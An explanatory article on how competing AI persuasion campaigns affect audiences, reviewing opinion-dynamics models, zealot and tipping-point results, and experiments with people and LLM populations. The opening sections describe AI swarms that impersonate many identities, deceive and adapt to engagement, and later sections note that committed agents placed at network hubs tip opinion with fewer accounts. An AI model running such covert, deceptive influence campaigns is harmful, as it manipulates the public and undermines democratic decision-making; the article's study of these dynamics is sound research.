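# Do competing AI persuasion campaigns cancel out or polarize people?

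## What it means for rival campaigns to cancel out, polarize or deadlock

Rival persuasion campaigns are organized efforts to move the same audience in opposite directions. Parties run them in elections, companies run them in disputes over regulation, and governments run them covertly in other countries. Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, make these campaigns cheaper because one operator can direct many software agents that write, argue and reply on their own. Much of the discussion of such campaigns considers only one at a time. When two compete, people often guess that their effects will cancel out or that they will polarize the audience into hostile camps. The campaigns may also deadlock, with neither side winning enough support to decide anything. These results can occur together, and whether any of them has occurred depends on what an observer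 measures.

### AI persuasion swarms

An AI persuasion swarm is a coordinated, persistent group of AI agents that post under many identities and adapt in order to move opinion. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), a policy article in *Science*, defines such swarms by five properties: the agents keep persistent identities and memories; coordinate toward shared objectives while varying tone and content; adapt in real time to engagement, platform signals and human responses; need little human oversight; and can work across several platforms. The article calls them "malicious AI swarms", but none of these properties requires malice, and a swarm that promoted vaccination could have all five.

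Copy-and-paste bots lack most of these properties. They repeat the same text, or boost the same posts, on a fixed schedule. The repetition inflates engagement figures, so ranking algorithms show the posts to more people, but it also makes the bots easier to identify, because detectors look for accounts that behave too much alike to be independent. Human-run networks of false accounts can vary their output, but this takes paid working hours. Schroeder and colleagues cite the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter operation, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the content and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout.

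AI-assisted writing differs from a swarm because it doesn't automatically use audience responses to shape the next message. A campaign worker who asks a chatbot to draft a post still chooses the account, the timing and the reply, though the text may be as persuasive as a swarm's. In the University of British Columbia statement *AI swarms could hijack democracy* (2026), Schroeder said, "Instead of repeating a script, swarms iterate." The statement, released that January, also described full-scale swarms as still theoretical.

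Schroeder and colleagues doubt that a friendly swarm deployed to counter a hostile one would compete on even terms, because platforms often reward outrage and well-meaning operators won't use deception or impersonation. Their doubt concerns relative strength, so it leaves open what happens to an audience when both swarms are equally strong and their operators are equally willing to use those tactics.

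### Opinion networks and committed agents

Researchers study such contests with opinion networks, which are sets of people or agents with links showing whose opinions each one sees. On many social media platforms, a link runs one way, from an account to its followers. *Opinion dynamics*, a review of the field by Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026), explains that the simplest network links everybody to everybody, while more realistic ones have a few hubs with very large audiences, or communities with few links between them. Each member holds an opinion, often a number from −1 (firmly against) to +1 (firmly for), and a rule determines how the opinion changes when the member reads what others post.

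Guenon des Mesnards, Hunter and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Bots and Assessing Their Impact in Social Networks*, use a rule of this kind:

new opinion = (1 − *w*) × old opinion + *w* × opinion in the post

The weight *w* measures how open the reader is. Someone at −0.5 with a *w* of 0.1 who reads a post at +1 moves a tenth of the way towards it, to −0.35. A committed agent, or zealot, has a *w* of zero, so it influences others but never changes its own opinion. Models of yes-or-no opinions can include zealots too. In *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model* (Mobilia, Petersen and Redner, 2007), ordinary voters repeatedly copy the opinion of a randomly chosen neighbour, while zealots never change theirs.

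A committed agent, or zealot, can represent a hardened partisan, and it represents an AI account at least as well. The operator sets the account's goal, replies from the audience don't change it, and the account never tires or loses interest. But a zealot in these models broadcasts one opinion, with constant force, to the same neighbours, while a swarm agent can keep its goal and change its message. For instance, it can send a person at −0.5 a mild post at −0.2 because a post at +1 would put that person off. In the equation, the agent can choose the opinion in the post and may also raise the reader's *w*. Results about zealots are therefore a better guide to how persistent AI campaigns are than to how skilfully they persuade.

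### Five outcomes with the same average

In this example, 50 people start at −0.5 and 50 at +0.5, and two campaigns argue for opposite ends of the scale. The table shows five possible outcomes. Variance, a measure of spread, starts at 0.25, and the last column compares the averages of the two original groups.

| Where the 100 people end up | Average | Variance | Gap between the original groups |
|---|---|---|---|
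| Everyone stays put | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Everyone moves to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each group moves to its own end, −1 or +1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 20 people at each of −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 to 1.2, depending on who goes where |
| 25 people from each group swap sides | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

A poll that reported only the average would show perfect cancellation in every row. But the second row is agreement, and the third is polarization. The third is also radicalization, because individuals have moved toward the ends of the scale. The fourth is fragmentation, a split into several clusters. In the last row, half the population has changed its mind, but the average and variance are unchanged. Mobilia and colleagues found a similar pattern when they put equal numbers of zealots on each side. The persuadable voters kept switching indefinitely while the average stayed around zero.

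The same pair of campaigns can lead to different rows, depending on who sees which messages. Suppose one side posts at −1 and the other at +1, with *w* still at 0.1. A person at −0.5 who reads the +1 post and then the −1 post moves to −0.35 and then back to −0.415, a little nearer the middle than where they started. If both groups repeatedly read both sides' posts, the population gathers close to 0. If people read only the campaign they already favour, the person at −0.5 moves to −0.55 instead and continues toward −1.

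Two opposed campaigns cancel out on an outcome when together they leave it where it would have been with neither. That outcome may be average opinion, the spread of opinions or a decision, so a claim that campaigns cancel out is only clear if it specifies which one.

A much stricter version requires every individual to end up where he or she would have been anyway. Singh, Moharir and Saharsrabudhe (2026), in *Opinion Dynamics with Memory Loss and Communication Delays*, work out when this happens in a network of people who say yes or no. In the basic version of their model, each person's probability of saying yes settles at a common value *p*\* if there are no bots. Bot *k* says yes with a fixed probability *η*ₖ, whatever anyone else says. The bots leave everybody at *p*\* exactly when, for each person *i*,

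Σₖ *s*ᵢₖ (*η*ₖ − *p*\*) = 0

where *s*ᵢₖ is the weight person *i* gives to bot *k*. Suppose *p*\* is 0.7. A bot at 0.9 and a bot at 0.1 look like opposites, but with equal weights they drag people toward no, because one sits 0.2 above the resting point and the other 0.6 below it. A bot at 0.9 and a bot at 0.5 would cancel. With two bots, the ratio of the weights must also be the same for every person. If the yes bot reaches mostly the young and the no bot mostly the old, the average can hold still while the two age groups move apart. Campaigns that choose their own audiences are unlikely to meet that condition by accident.

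### Spread, distance and dislike

For *N* people with opinions *x*ᵢ and average *x̄*, the variance is

*V* = (1/*N*) Σᵢ (*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)²

*Competing Influence in LLM Populations* (Nasim and Fay, 2026), a simulation of two LLM campaigns, measures polarization by variance, the average squared distance from the mean opinion. Everyone in the starting population is 0.5 from the mean, so the variance is 0.25. Opinions run from −1 to +1, so the maximum variance is 1, which occurs when half the population is at each end of the scale.

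Variance can be higher for a population split into several clusters than for one split into two camps. In the fourth row of the table, five equal clusters, one of them in the exact centre, score 0.5, twice the score of two camps with nobody between them. Starnini and colleagues observe that scholars agree on what minimal and maximal polarization look like but have no standard way to rank the distributions in between. Measuring fragmentation requires a count of clusters, such as the effective number of opinions, 1/Σ*p*ⱼ², where *p*ⱼ is the share of people holding opinion *j*. It equals 2 for the starting population and 5 for the fourth row.

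The gap between group averages measures how far apart two groups are, such as Democrats and Republicans or two online communities. The group labels must not depend on the opinions being measured. The gap contributes to total variance, which is the sum of the variance within groups and the variance between them. For two groups of equal size, the variance between them is (gap/2)². If the original groups in the fourth row stay as far apart as the five positions allow, the gap is 1.2, the variance between groups is 0.36 and the variance within them is 0.14. If the groups mix completely, the variance between them is zero and the whole 0.5 lies within them. A campaign can therefore widen the range of views inside each party while bringing the parties closer together.

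None of these figures measures dislike. Political scientists use the term affective polarization for warmth toward one's own group and hostility toward the other, and as Starnini and colleagues note, it rests on identity more than on the content of opinions. Two people can hold identical views on tax and detest each other's party. Rival campaigns that mock the other side's supporters might leave every number in the table unchanged and still make the two groups angrier. Opinion models that assign each person only a position on one issue offer no evidence about this hostility, and researchers running an experiment have to ask people about their feelings separately to measure it.

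### Deadlock

A group's decision is deadlocked when no side reaches the required majority. If the group must vote for or against and people at 0 abstain, every row of the table ends in deadlock, including the row in which everyone agrees on the middle. Deadlock can therefore occur with a variance of either 0 or 1, though a compromise at 0 would pass easily in the first case and please nobody in the second.

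The vote can also change while the average and variance of opinion barely move. Suppose the campaigns leave 60 people at +0.4 and 40 at −0.6. The average is still 0 and the variance is 0.24, almost the same as before, so by the usual measures the campaigns cancelled out. But the vote has gone from a tie to 60–40, which is enough to win under majority rule, though not under a two-thirds rule.

Stubborn agents seem especially good at blocking agreement. Mobilia and colleagues conclude that a handful of zealots can prevent consensus or even a robust majority. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) reports that making up to 10% of the agents in LLM populations stubborn moved the final average by at most 0.15, but the rate of consensus fell far more. In one population, run on a small three-billion-parameter model, it dropped from 90.7% to 16.7%, with no rise in polarization. A body that needs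 unanimity can therefore deadlock even when opinion hasn't swung or split into camps.

### The four-way comparison

To find out whether campaigns A and B cancel, a researcher needs four versions of the same population: one with no campaign, one with A only, one with B only and one with both. Write *M*₀, *M*_A, *M*_B and *M*_AB for the chosen outcome in each. The campaigns cancel on that outcome if *M*_AB equals *M*₀ while *M*_A and *M*_B differ from it. The single-campaign versions matter because two campaigns that persuade nobody also produce a zero when they run together. They also allow a check on whether the effects simply add up:

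interaction = (*M*_AB − *M*₀) − (*M*_A − *M*₀) − (*M*_B − *M*₀)

An interaction of zero means that each campaign has the same effect it would have had alone, and any other value means that a rival's presence changes how the audience responds.

Comparing opinions before and after two rival campaigns is no substitute for a matched baseline, the version with no campaign, because opinions can shift without one. Nasim and Fay built populations of 30 LLM agents and ran all four versions with the same network, personas and starting attitudes. With no campaign, the average attitude drifted by between −0.15 and +0.15, depending on the claim under discussion, and the variance fell by 29% to 45%. Anyone who made only a before-and-after comparison in such a population would have credited the rival campaigns with a calming effect that would have partly or mostly occurred without them.

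On one claim, that social media use is a principal cause of the recent rise in adolescents' mental-health problems, the rival campaigns nearly canceled out. Each campaign alone moved the average opinion about 0.05 in its own direction on a two-unit scale, and together they barely moved it. Both effects were small, so there was little to cancel. The campaigns canceled out only in their effect on the average, because opinions ended less spread out when both ran than when neither did.

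On a real platform, nobody can observe *M*₀ once the campaigns have begun. Guenon des Mesnards and colleagues define the impact of a set of Twitter bots as the average opinion with the bots present minus the average without them. They cannot rerun Twitter without its bots, so they calculate the second average from a model in which stubborn users, including the bots, determine the opinions everyone else settles on. The accuracy of the estimate therefore depends on how well the model describes people's responses to what they read.

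## Fixed supporters on both sides of a yes-or-no question

Two models give different results for a population of 1,000 in which 50 people on each side of a yes-or-no question never change their minds and the other 900 all begin on side B. In the voter model, the 900 become almost evenly divided within a few dozen rounds of conversation. In the naming game, which researchers first built to study how a group settles on a shared vocabulary, about 94% of the 900 continue to hold B. The results differ because the models use different copying rules, which determine what a persuadable person does on hearing an opinion.

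### The voter model with zealots

In the voter model, persuadable voters copy the opinions of randomly chosen neighbours, while zealots never change theirs. Voters are no more likely to copy a zealot than any other neighbour. Mobilia and colleagues update one randomly chosen voter at a time, and in their simplest version all voters are neighbours of one another.

Let *N* be the size of the population, *N*₊ and *N*₋ the numbers of persuadable voters for and against, and *Z*₊ and *Z*₋ the numbers of zealots. At each step, the probabilities that the "for" camp gains or loses a member are

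gain: *N*₋(*N*₊ + *Z*₊) / [*N*(*N* − 1)]

loss: *N*₊(*N*₋ + *Z*₋) / [*N*(*N* − 1)]

To gain a member, the camp needs the model to select a persuadable opponent, who must then happen to pick a supporter. The camp stops growing, on average, when the two probabilities are equal. The product *N*₊*N*₋ appears in both and drops out, which leaves *N*₋*Z*₊ = *N*₊*Z*₋. Persuadable voters therefore divide in the same ratio as the zealots, and the average lead (the share for minus the share against) is

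(*z*₊ − *z*₋) / (*z*₊ + *z*₋)

where *z*₊ and *z*₋ are the zealots' shares of the population. Neither the number of persuadable voters nor their starting opinions affect the result. With 120 zealots for and 60 against in a population of 1,000, the average lead is one third. With 162 against 18 it is 0.8.

If both sides double their zealots, the average lead stays the same. If both add the same number, the larger side's lead shrinks. For example, adding 100 zealots to each side turns 120 against 60 into 220 against 160, and the lead falls from 0.33 to 0.16. The lead changes gradually with the number of zealots, and there is no threshold at which one side suddenly wins.

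The average hides a good deal of movement, because the lead at any moment wanders. For *Z* zealots on each side, Mobilia and colleagues find that the probability of a lead *m* among the persuadable voters is proportional to (1/*s* − *m*²)^(*Z*−1), where *s* is the persuadable share of the population. When *Z* is large this is close to a bell curve centred on zero, with

variance ≈ 1 / [2*s*(*Z* − 1)]

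With 1,000 voters and 8 zealots per side, the formula gives a standard deviation of about 0.27, so a 64 to 36 split among the persuadable voters would be ordinary. With 128 zealots per side, the standard deviation falls to about 0.07, and a typical departure from an even split is only 54 to 46. With one zealot per side, the exponent is zero, and every split is equally likely, from all in favor to all against.

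The bell curve is slightly too wide when there are few zealots. *The multi-allelic Moran process as a multi-zealot voter model* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026) derives the exact distribution, which has a standard deviation of about 0.24 with 8 zealots per side. The formula also confirms that the distribution is flat with one zealot per side, for any number of persuadable voters.

### Why equal growth holds the population near an even split

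When persuadable voters copy each other, a supporter is as likely to convert an opponent as an opponent is to convert a supporter, so the lead drifts at random. Without fixed supporters, a finite population always ends up unanimous, and each side's chance of winning equals its starting share.

Zealots on both sides pull the lead back toward zero. When the "for" camp is ahead, the zealots against have more people to convert than the zealots for, so on average they convert more people. This pull is proportional to the zealots' total share of the population. Adding equal numbers of zealots to both sides therefore strengthens the pull but not the random drift, so the lead stays within a narrower range around zero.

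Suppose two equal campaigns compete for persuadable voters who start evenly split. Zealots on one side only would bring everybody over to it. With equal numbers of zealots on both sides, the lead averaged over many runs is zero, the same as with no zealots, so by that measure the campaigns cancel perfectly. But zealots on both sides also deadlock a population that would otherwise end in unanimous agreement, half the time on each side. With 128 zealots per side, it would almost never reach even a 60% majority.

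Mobilia and colleagues emphasize that the width of the band depends on the number of zealots and hardly at all on the size of the population. Eight zealots per side limit the lead about as tightly among a million voters as among a thousand. This result describes the long run, which can take a very long time to reach, so it can make a small campaign look more powerful than it is. An initial lead fades at a rate equal to the zealots' total share of the population, so it takes roughly *N*/(2*Z*) rounds to fade, where a round gives each voter one chance to update on average. With eight zealots per side, that is about 60 rounds in a population of 1,000 and more than 60,000 in a population of a million. At one round a day, the larger population would need about 170 years.

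Greater reach can speed this up. Braha and de Aguiar also consider a random network in which each persuadable voter hears all the zealots but only *d* other people on average. The zealots then act as if there were (*n* − 1)/*d* times as many of them, where *n* is the number of persuadable voters. For 1,000 persuadable voters with 50 contacts each, the factor is about 20, so 8 zealots per side have the effect of about 160. Accounts on either side that reach everybody would have a similar advantage if ordinary users hear mainly from friends.

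The arrangement of the network also affects how much disagreement people see among their neighbours when the population is evenly split. Mobilia and colleagues place voters on a ring, where each can copy only the two beside them. Persuadable voters between two zealots of the same party all end up supporting that party and stay that way. Between zealots of opposite parties, voters form two solid blocks, and the boundary between the blocks moves back and forth. The population can therefore sit near 50–50 while most people have neighbours who all agree with them.

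*Opinion fluctuations and disagreement in social networks* (Acemoglu, Como and colleagues, 2010) proves that disagreement can also persist in a more general model, where people hold opinions on a continuous scale and move part of the way towards whoever they meet. The voter model is the special case in which they move the whole way. If the network contains stubborn agents with different opinions, the rest never reach a consensus. Their individual opinions keep fluctuating, and only the long-run pattern of fluctuation is stable.

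That pattern depends on each person's position in the network. Each person's long-run average opinion is a weighted average of their neighbours' long-run averages, with the stubborn agents fixed at their own positions. In a chain of three people between a stubborn agent at −1 and another at +1, with equal weights, the three average −0.5, 0 and +0.5. But in networks where opinions circulate quickly and few links lead to stubborn agents, almost everybody has nearly the same long-run average. People can still disagree at any moment, because their opinions don't necessarily fluctuate together. Disagreement lasts in this model because people keep hearing, directly or through others, from stubborn agents on both sides, even though nobody dislikes the other side, avoids it or reacts against its messages.

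### The naming game with two committed groups

In the voter model, a person immediately replaces their opinion with a neighbour's. In the naming game, a person can hold both opinions before settling on one. *Evolution of opinions on social networks* (Xie, Emenheiser and colleagues, 2012) uses a two-opinion version of the game, in which each person holds A, B or both. At each step, a randomly chosen speaker voices an opinion to a random neighbour, picking one at random if the speaker holds both. If the listener already holds that opinion, both people keep only that opinion. Otherwise, the listener adds it and now holds both. Committed agents take part in these exchanges but never change their opinion.

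Someone who holds only B must hear A at least twice, without settling back on B in between, to switch to holding only A. When almost everyone says B, most people who waver soon return to it, a protection that majorities don't have in the voter model.

Let *p*_A and *p*_B be the committed shares of the population, and *n*_A, *n*_B and *n*_AB the shares of persuadable people holding A only, B only or both. The five shares add up to 1. In a very large population where anybody can meet anybody, they change as follows:

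d*n*_A/d*t* = −*n*_A*n*_B + *n*_AB² + *n*_A*n*_AB + (3/2)*p*_A*n*_AB − *p*_B*n*_A

d*n*_B/d*t* = −*n*_A*n*_B + *n*_AB² + *n*_B*n*_AB + (3/2)*p*_B*n*_AB − *p*_A*n*_B

The negative terms in the first equation represent people who held only A and start to hold both A and B after hearing B from a persuadable or committed speaker. The positive terms represent people who held both and now hold only A. When two people who hold both meet, they both settle on whichever opinion the speaker voices. Others switch to A alone after meeting someone who holds A. The factor is 3/2 because a person who holds both always settles on A when a committed A agent speaks to them, and settles on A half the time when they speak to a committed A agent.

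If the two committed groups have the same size *p*, subtracting the second equation from the first gives

d(*n*_A − *n*_B)/d*t* = (*n*_A − *n*_B)(*n*_AB − *p*)

Either side's lead therefore grows when the share of people holding both opinions is larger than *p*, and shrinks when it is smaller. People who hold both tend to settle on the more common opinion, which enlarges the majority. The committed agents reduce the majority, because those on the losing side have more people they can move from one opinion to holding both.

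The population can be at rest in two ways: with *n*_A = *n*_B, an even mixture, or with *n*_AB = *p*. If *n*_AB = *p*, the shares holding a single opinion must add up to what remains, so *n*_A + *n*_B = 1 − 3*p*. Setting the first equation to zero gives *n*_A*n*_B = 2.5*p*². Two numbers with this sum and product exist only if (1 − 3*p*)² is at least 10*p*², which means

*p* ≤ 1/(3 + √10) ≈ 0.1623

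Below this value there are two stable outcomes, one with a majority for A and one with a majority for B. The even mixture is unstable, so a small lead for either side grows. Above this value, the even mixture is the only outcome. The table shows the outcomes the equations predict when all persuadable members start at B. Percentages are of the whole population, including committed agents.

| Committed on each side | Persuadable, B only | Persuadable, A only | Persuadable, both |
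|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 84% | 0.7% | 5% |
| 10% | 66% | 4% | 10% |
| 15% | 41% | 14% | 15% |
| 17% | 25% | 25% | 16% |

Equal campaigns have very little effect on an established majority when they are small. As the campaigns grow, the majority shrinks, and it disappears when each campaign is just past 16%. Large equal campaigns therefore don't cancel out if cancelling out means preserving the majority that would have existed with no campaign, because they turn that majority into an even split.

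For unequal groups, Xie and colleagues map the outcomes for every combination of *p*_A and *p*_B. In one region, where both shares are fairly small and not too different, the population keeps whichever majority it had at the start. Everywhere else, each combination has a single stable outcome, whatever the starting opinions. The two curves that separate the regions meet where each group makes up 16.2% of the population.

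Real populations are finite, so a run of chance meetings can overturn a majority even in the first region. In a simulation with 15.4% committed on each side, just below the threshold, the population switched repeatedly between A and B majorities. With 20% on each side, it hovered around an even split. The waiting time between switches grows exponentially with population size, so a large population's majority is effectively permanent unless the committed groups are close to the threshold.

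### How a rival changes the tipping point

A campaign with no opponent needs far fewer supporters. *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011) models a population in which some agents are committed to A and everyone else starts at B. If the committed share is below about 10% (9.8% in the large-population equations), the time B keeps its majority grows exponentially with population size. Above that threshold, A takes over, and the time it needs grows only logarithmically. As the committed share approaches the threshold, the share holding only B falls to about 65%, then drops abruptly to zero. Baronchelli's review *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017) notes a similar threshold in some very different models, and a range of 10% to 40% in naming games where people vary in how committed they are.

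An opposing campaign can therefore preserve a majority that would otherwise be lost. A campaign for A with 12% of the population converts everyone if it is unopposed. If another 12% are committed to B, the same equations leave about 58% of the population as persuadable people who hold only B and 6% as persuadable people who hold only A. The B campaign alone would have changed nothing, because every persuadable person already agreed with it, but it decides the result when A is also campaigning. Adding up the effects of the two separate campaigns would miss this.

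However, a small advantage in committed agents can overturn a majority. As B's committed group grows, A needs more committed agents in total but a smaller advantage over B. The required advantage is about 10 percentage points when B has no committed agents, and it falls to zero as B's committed share of the population approaches 16.2%. Xie, Emenheiser and colleagues illustrate this with a random network of 200 people with an average of six contacts each. With 20 people committed to each side, a B majority was still in place after 2,500 time steps. With 25 committed to A and 20 to B, an A majority replaced it within 250. In the voter model, 25 zealots against 20 would produce an average lead of only 0.11.

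Once B's committed share exceeds 16.2%, the abrupt jump disappears, and adding committed A agents increases A's support gradually, much as in the voter model. Two large campaigns can therefore compete for small margins, while two medium-sized ones risk a sudden reversal of the majority.

A third campaign can help one of its rivals. In *Divide-and-conquer policy in the Naming Game*, Ma, Cross and colleagues (2023) start with a population that holds B and add groups committed to A and to C. At first, the more people are committed to C, the fewer committed supporters A needs to win, because C's supporters also weaken support for B. Once C's group reaches about 7.7% of the population, it mainly competes with A, and the number of supporters A needs rises again.

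These percentages don't translate directly into numbers of AI accounts, because everybody in the model speaks equally often, whereas an automated account can post far more than a person. A swarm's share of what people hear is probably a better guide to its strength than its share of accounts.

### Tipping among people

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested whether a committed minority can change a convention that a group has settled on. They recruited 194 participants online and divided them into 10 groups of 20 to 30. In each round, group members met in random pairs, saw a picture of a face and each typed a name for it without knowing the other's choice. Pairs earned money if their names matched and lost money if they didn't. Participants saw only their own and their partner's choices and didn't know how large the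 group was. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then introduced confederates who always used a different name.

The 10 groups formed five pairs. In each pair, confederates made up less than 25% of one group and at least 25% of the other. In the groups with smaller minorities, an average of only 6% of the other participants were using the new name by the final round. In the groups with larger minorities, 72% to 100% of the other participants adopted it where confederates made up 25% to 27%, and all of them did at 31%. In one pair, the group where the new name caught on had just one more confederate than the group where it didn't.

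The largest minority that failed was 21% and the smallest that succeeded was 25%, so the tipping point in these groups lay between the two. Centola and colleagues point out that this is higher than the 10% in the basic naming game. It fits a model in which people remember roughly their last 12 encounters and choose the name most likely to match their next partner's. In that model, the tipping point rises as people remember more encounters, because a longer record of the old convention takes longer to outweigh, but it stays well below 50% even when they remember more than 100.

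This is good evidence that tipping points exist in human groups, but 10 small groups are too few to establish a general threshold, and Centola and colleagues say they don't expect 25% to be universal. Their participants had no attachment to a name for a stranger's face, and they lost money whenever they failed to match. People have reasons and loyalties behind their views on abortion or immigration, and they don't lose money for disagreeing with a stranger. The confederates also had no organized opponents, so the experiment didn't test the two-sided predictions. Voting games with stubborn bots on both sides come closer to doing so.

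### Tipping among language models

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran a similar experiment without people. Each population was 24 copies of one language model, or 48 for Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Two agents at a time each chose one of two letters as a name. They gained 100 points if their choices matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Most agents had a memory of their last five interactions, and none was instructed to seek agreement across the population. The researchers started with all the agents agreed on one letter, then added agents that always used the other.

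The share of committed agents needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2% (a single agent) in a Llama-3-70B-Instruct population to 67% (a majority) with Llama-2-70b-Chat. Much of the variation depended on which letter the population had agreed on. In every model, populations starting from scratch settled on one of the two letters more often than the other, even though individual agents with no history showed no significant preference between them. Overturning a convention on the favoured letter took many more committed agents. In Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct populations, agreement on the less favoured letter collapsed without any committed agents.

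Critics objected that such results may only reflect what the models absorbed in training, and that a model's choice of a previously successful word is trivial. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that this overlooks the tipping points and the preference that emerges only in the group. The reply is persuasive about populations of language models, but it gives no reason to read the thresholds as estimates for people, and the original paper doesn't treat its agents as stand-ins for people. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones.

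Later work has found the same imbalance on a larger scale. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) used four language models to measure the threshold for every pair of names in several sets. In populations of a small DeepSeek model, a committed 3% of agents were enough to replace one emotion word with another, while the reverse change required more than 63%. Some changes were impossible at any committed share, although a few of these became possible when the committed agents promoted a third word first. Fewer than 10% of such indirect routes reduced the total number of agents required.

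Where committed agents sit in a network can matter as much as the choice of word. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 agents using decision rules extracted from four language models. On the network where links were most unevenly distributed, the median threshold was 3% when committed agents held the best-connected positions, 16% when placed at random and 35% when they had the fewest links.

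These results mean that rival campaigns with equal numbers of fixed supporters won't necessarily have equal influence. Equal groups produce symmetrical outcomes in both mathematical models because the two opinions are interchangeable. If the audience leans towards one answer, or one side's supporters are the hubs of the network, that side would probably win even if the two groups were the same size.

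### What depends on the copying rule

The voter model and the naming game predict different fates for an existing majority because people in them respond differently to a minority opinion. *Nonlinear q-voter model with inflexible zealots* (Mobilia, 2015) shows this with a small change to the voter model, in which a persuadable voter consults a group of *q* neighbours (*q* ≥ 2) and adopts their opinion only if they all agree. When zealots are a small share of the population and equally divided between the two parties, an even split becomes rare. Nearly all persuadable voters support one party for a long period, then switch to the other, and this repeats indefinitely. The lead averages zero over a long time, but a poll on almost any day would show one party far ahead.

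| Copying rule | Few committed agents, equal on both sides | Many committed agents, equal on both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Copy one random contact (voter model) | Wide fluctuations around an even split | Narrow fluctuations around an even split |
| Copy only a unanimous group of contacts (*q*-voter model) | Long periods near unanimity, first for one side and then for the other | Fluctuations around an even split |
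| Hold both opinions before dropping one (naming game) | The existing majority survives | Even mixture |

Tipping points appear when people copy a common opinion more than in proportion to how common it is. *Breaking coexistence* (2025) examines a voter model with zealots on one side only, in which an exponent, also written *q*, sets the strength of this tendency. Copying is exactly proportional at *q* = 1. At *q* = 0.8, the population moves gradually towards the zealots' opinion as their number grows, while at *q* = 3 it barely moves until the zealots reach a critical number, and then it jumps.

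In *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026), voters sometimes adopt the opposite of the opinion they encounter. Suppose one side has three fixed supporters and the other has two. If all the other voters always imitate, 60% of them support the larger side on average. If they do the opposite even occasionally, that advantage shrinks towards zero as the electorate grows, because the five fixed supporters become a smaller part of what people hear while voters do the opposite just as often. An even result in such a population would therefore be weak evidence that the two campaigns were evenly matched.

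People may also change what they do without changing what they think. *Control of Complex Social Systems via Committed Minorities and Opinion Broadcast* (Raineri, Ye and Zino, 2026) models people who each have an action and an opinion. They gain from acting as their neighbours do, tend towards the average of their neighbours' opinions, and do worse when their own action and opinion conflict. The share of committed people needed to change everyone's behaviour ranges from a small minority to almost half the population, depending on the weight of each factor.

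Under all three rules in the table, unanimity can't last while people keep hearing from committed agents on both sides, and large, equal committed groups bring the population close to an even split. Whether an existing majority survives smaller campaigns depends on the rule. So does the effect of having a slightly larger committed group than the opponent, which produces a slightly larger share of the population in the voter model but can produce a large majority in the naming game. Centola and colleagues' participants behaved as a threshold rule predicts, in a task that paid them to match. Thresholds are therefore most plausible for questions on which people want to agree with those around them, such as which word, hashtag or platform to use. For private political opinions, the experiments described here give no strong reason to prefer one rule to another.

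## Extremists at both ends of an opinion scale

Models with a continuous opinion scale can represent radicalization because they track how strongly people hold a view, while yes-or-no models track only which side people take. In the simplest continuous models, two equal campaigns at opposite ends of the scale bring the whole audience to the middle. Under other assumptions about whom people listen to, the same campaigns can split the audience between the ends or move nearly all of it to one end.

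### Simple averaging

In DeGroot averaging, which takes its name from the statistician Morris DeGroot, people repeatedly replace their opinion with a weighted average of their own opinion and the opinions they hear. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) includes the example of a person who puts a third of the weight on her own opinion and a third on each of two sources that never change. If the sources are at −1 and +1 and she starts at +0.9, she moves to 0.3, then 0.1, then 0.03, and approaches 0. More generally, someone who gives weight *a* to the source at −1 and weight *b* to the source at +1 settles at

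(*b* − *a*) / (*a* + *b*)

A person equally exposed to both campaigns ends up at 0, whatever their starting opinion, so two equal campaigns can change the average opinion. If everybody started at +0.4, they would stay there with no campaigns and end up at 0 with both.

Averaging also limits how extreme people can become. *Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks* (2012) proves that if campaign accounts are the only stubborn agents in a connected network, everyone's final opinion is a weighted average of the campaigns' positions, so nobody can end up outside the range of those positions.

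Equal campaigns can still spread opinions out if people see different amounts of each. In the table, half the audience favours one campaign and half favours the other to the same degree, so both get equal attention overall.

| Attention to the −1 and +1 campaigns in each half | Where the halves settle | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 in both | Both at 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60–40 and 40–60 | −0.2 and +0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |
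| 80–20 and 20–80 | −0.6 and +0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 100–0 and 0–100 | −1 and +1 | 0 | 1 |

If half an audience starts at −0.5 and half at +0.5, a 60–40 split of attention brings the halves closer together, a 75–25 split leaves them where they are, and an 80–20 split pushes them apart.

Conversation between the halves narrows the gap between their opinions. If people in the 80–20 row give half their weight to the campaigns and half to the average opinion of the whole audience, they settle at −0.3 and +0.3, with a variance of 0.09. That is lower than the starting variance, but the campaigns still kept the audience divided, because without them the same conversations would have brought everybody to 0.

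The volume of campaigning matters too. Takesue (2020), in *A noisy opinion formation model with two opposing mass media*, simulated 1,000 people who each followed one of two outlets with fixed, opposite positions. People moved slightly towards their neighbours' opinions, and random errors prevented full agreement. When one interaction in 1,000 was with an outlet, opinions varied less than with no outlets, even if the outlets were far more extreme than anybody's starting opinion. When half of all interactions were with an outlet, the audience split into two camps. Takesue's explanation is that rare contact works like extra links in the network, giving distant people a shared influence that spreads through their neighbours. With frequent contact, the outlets' positions outweigh neighbours' opinions.

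### Bounded confidence

In these averaging models, people give a source the same weight however far its position is from their own. Under a bounded confidence rule, people respond only to opinions close enough to theirs. If the limit is 0.4, someone at 0 ignores posts at −1 and +1, and only people already beyond −0.6 or +0.6 respond to the posts at their end of the scale. Researchers also compare simulated populations of language models with this rule.

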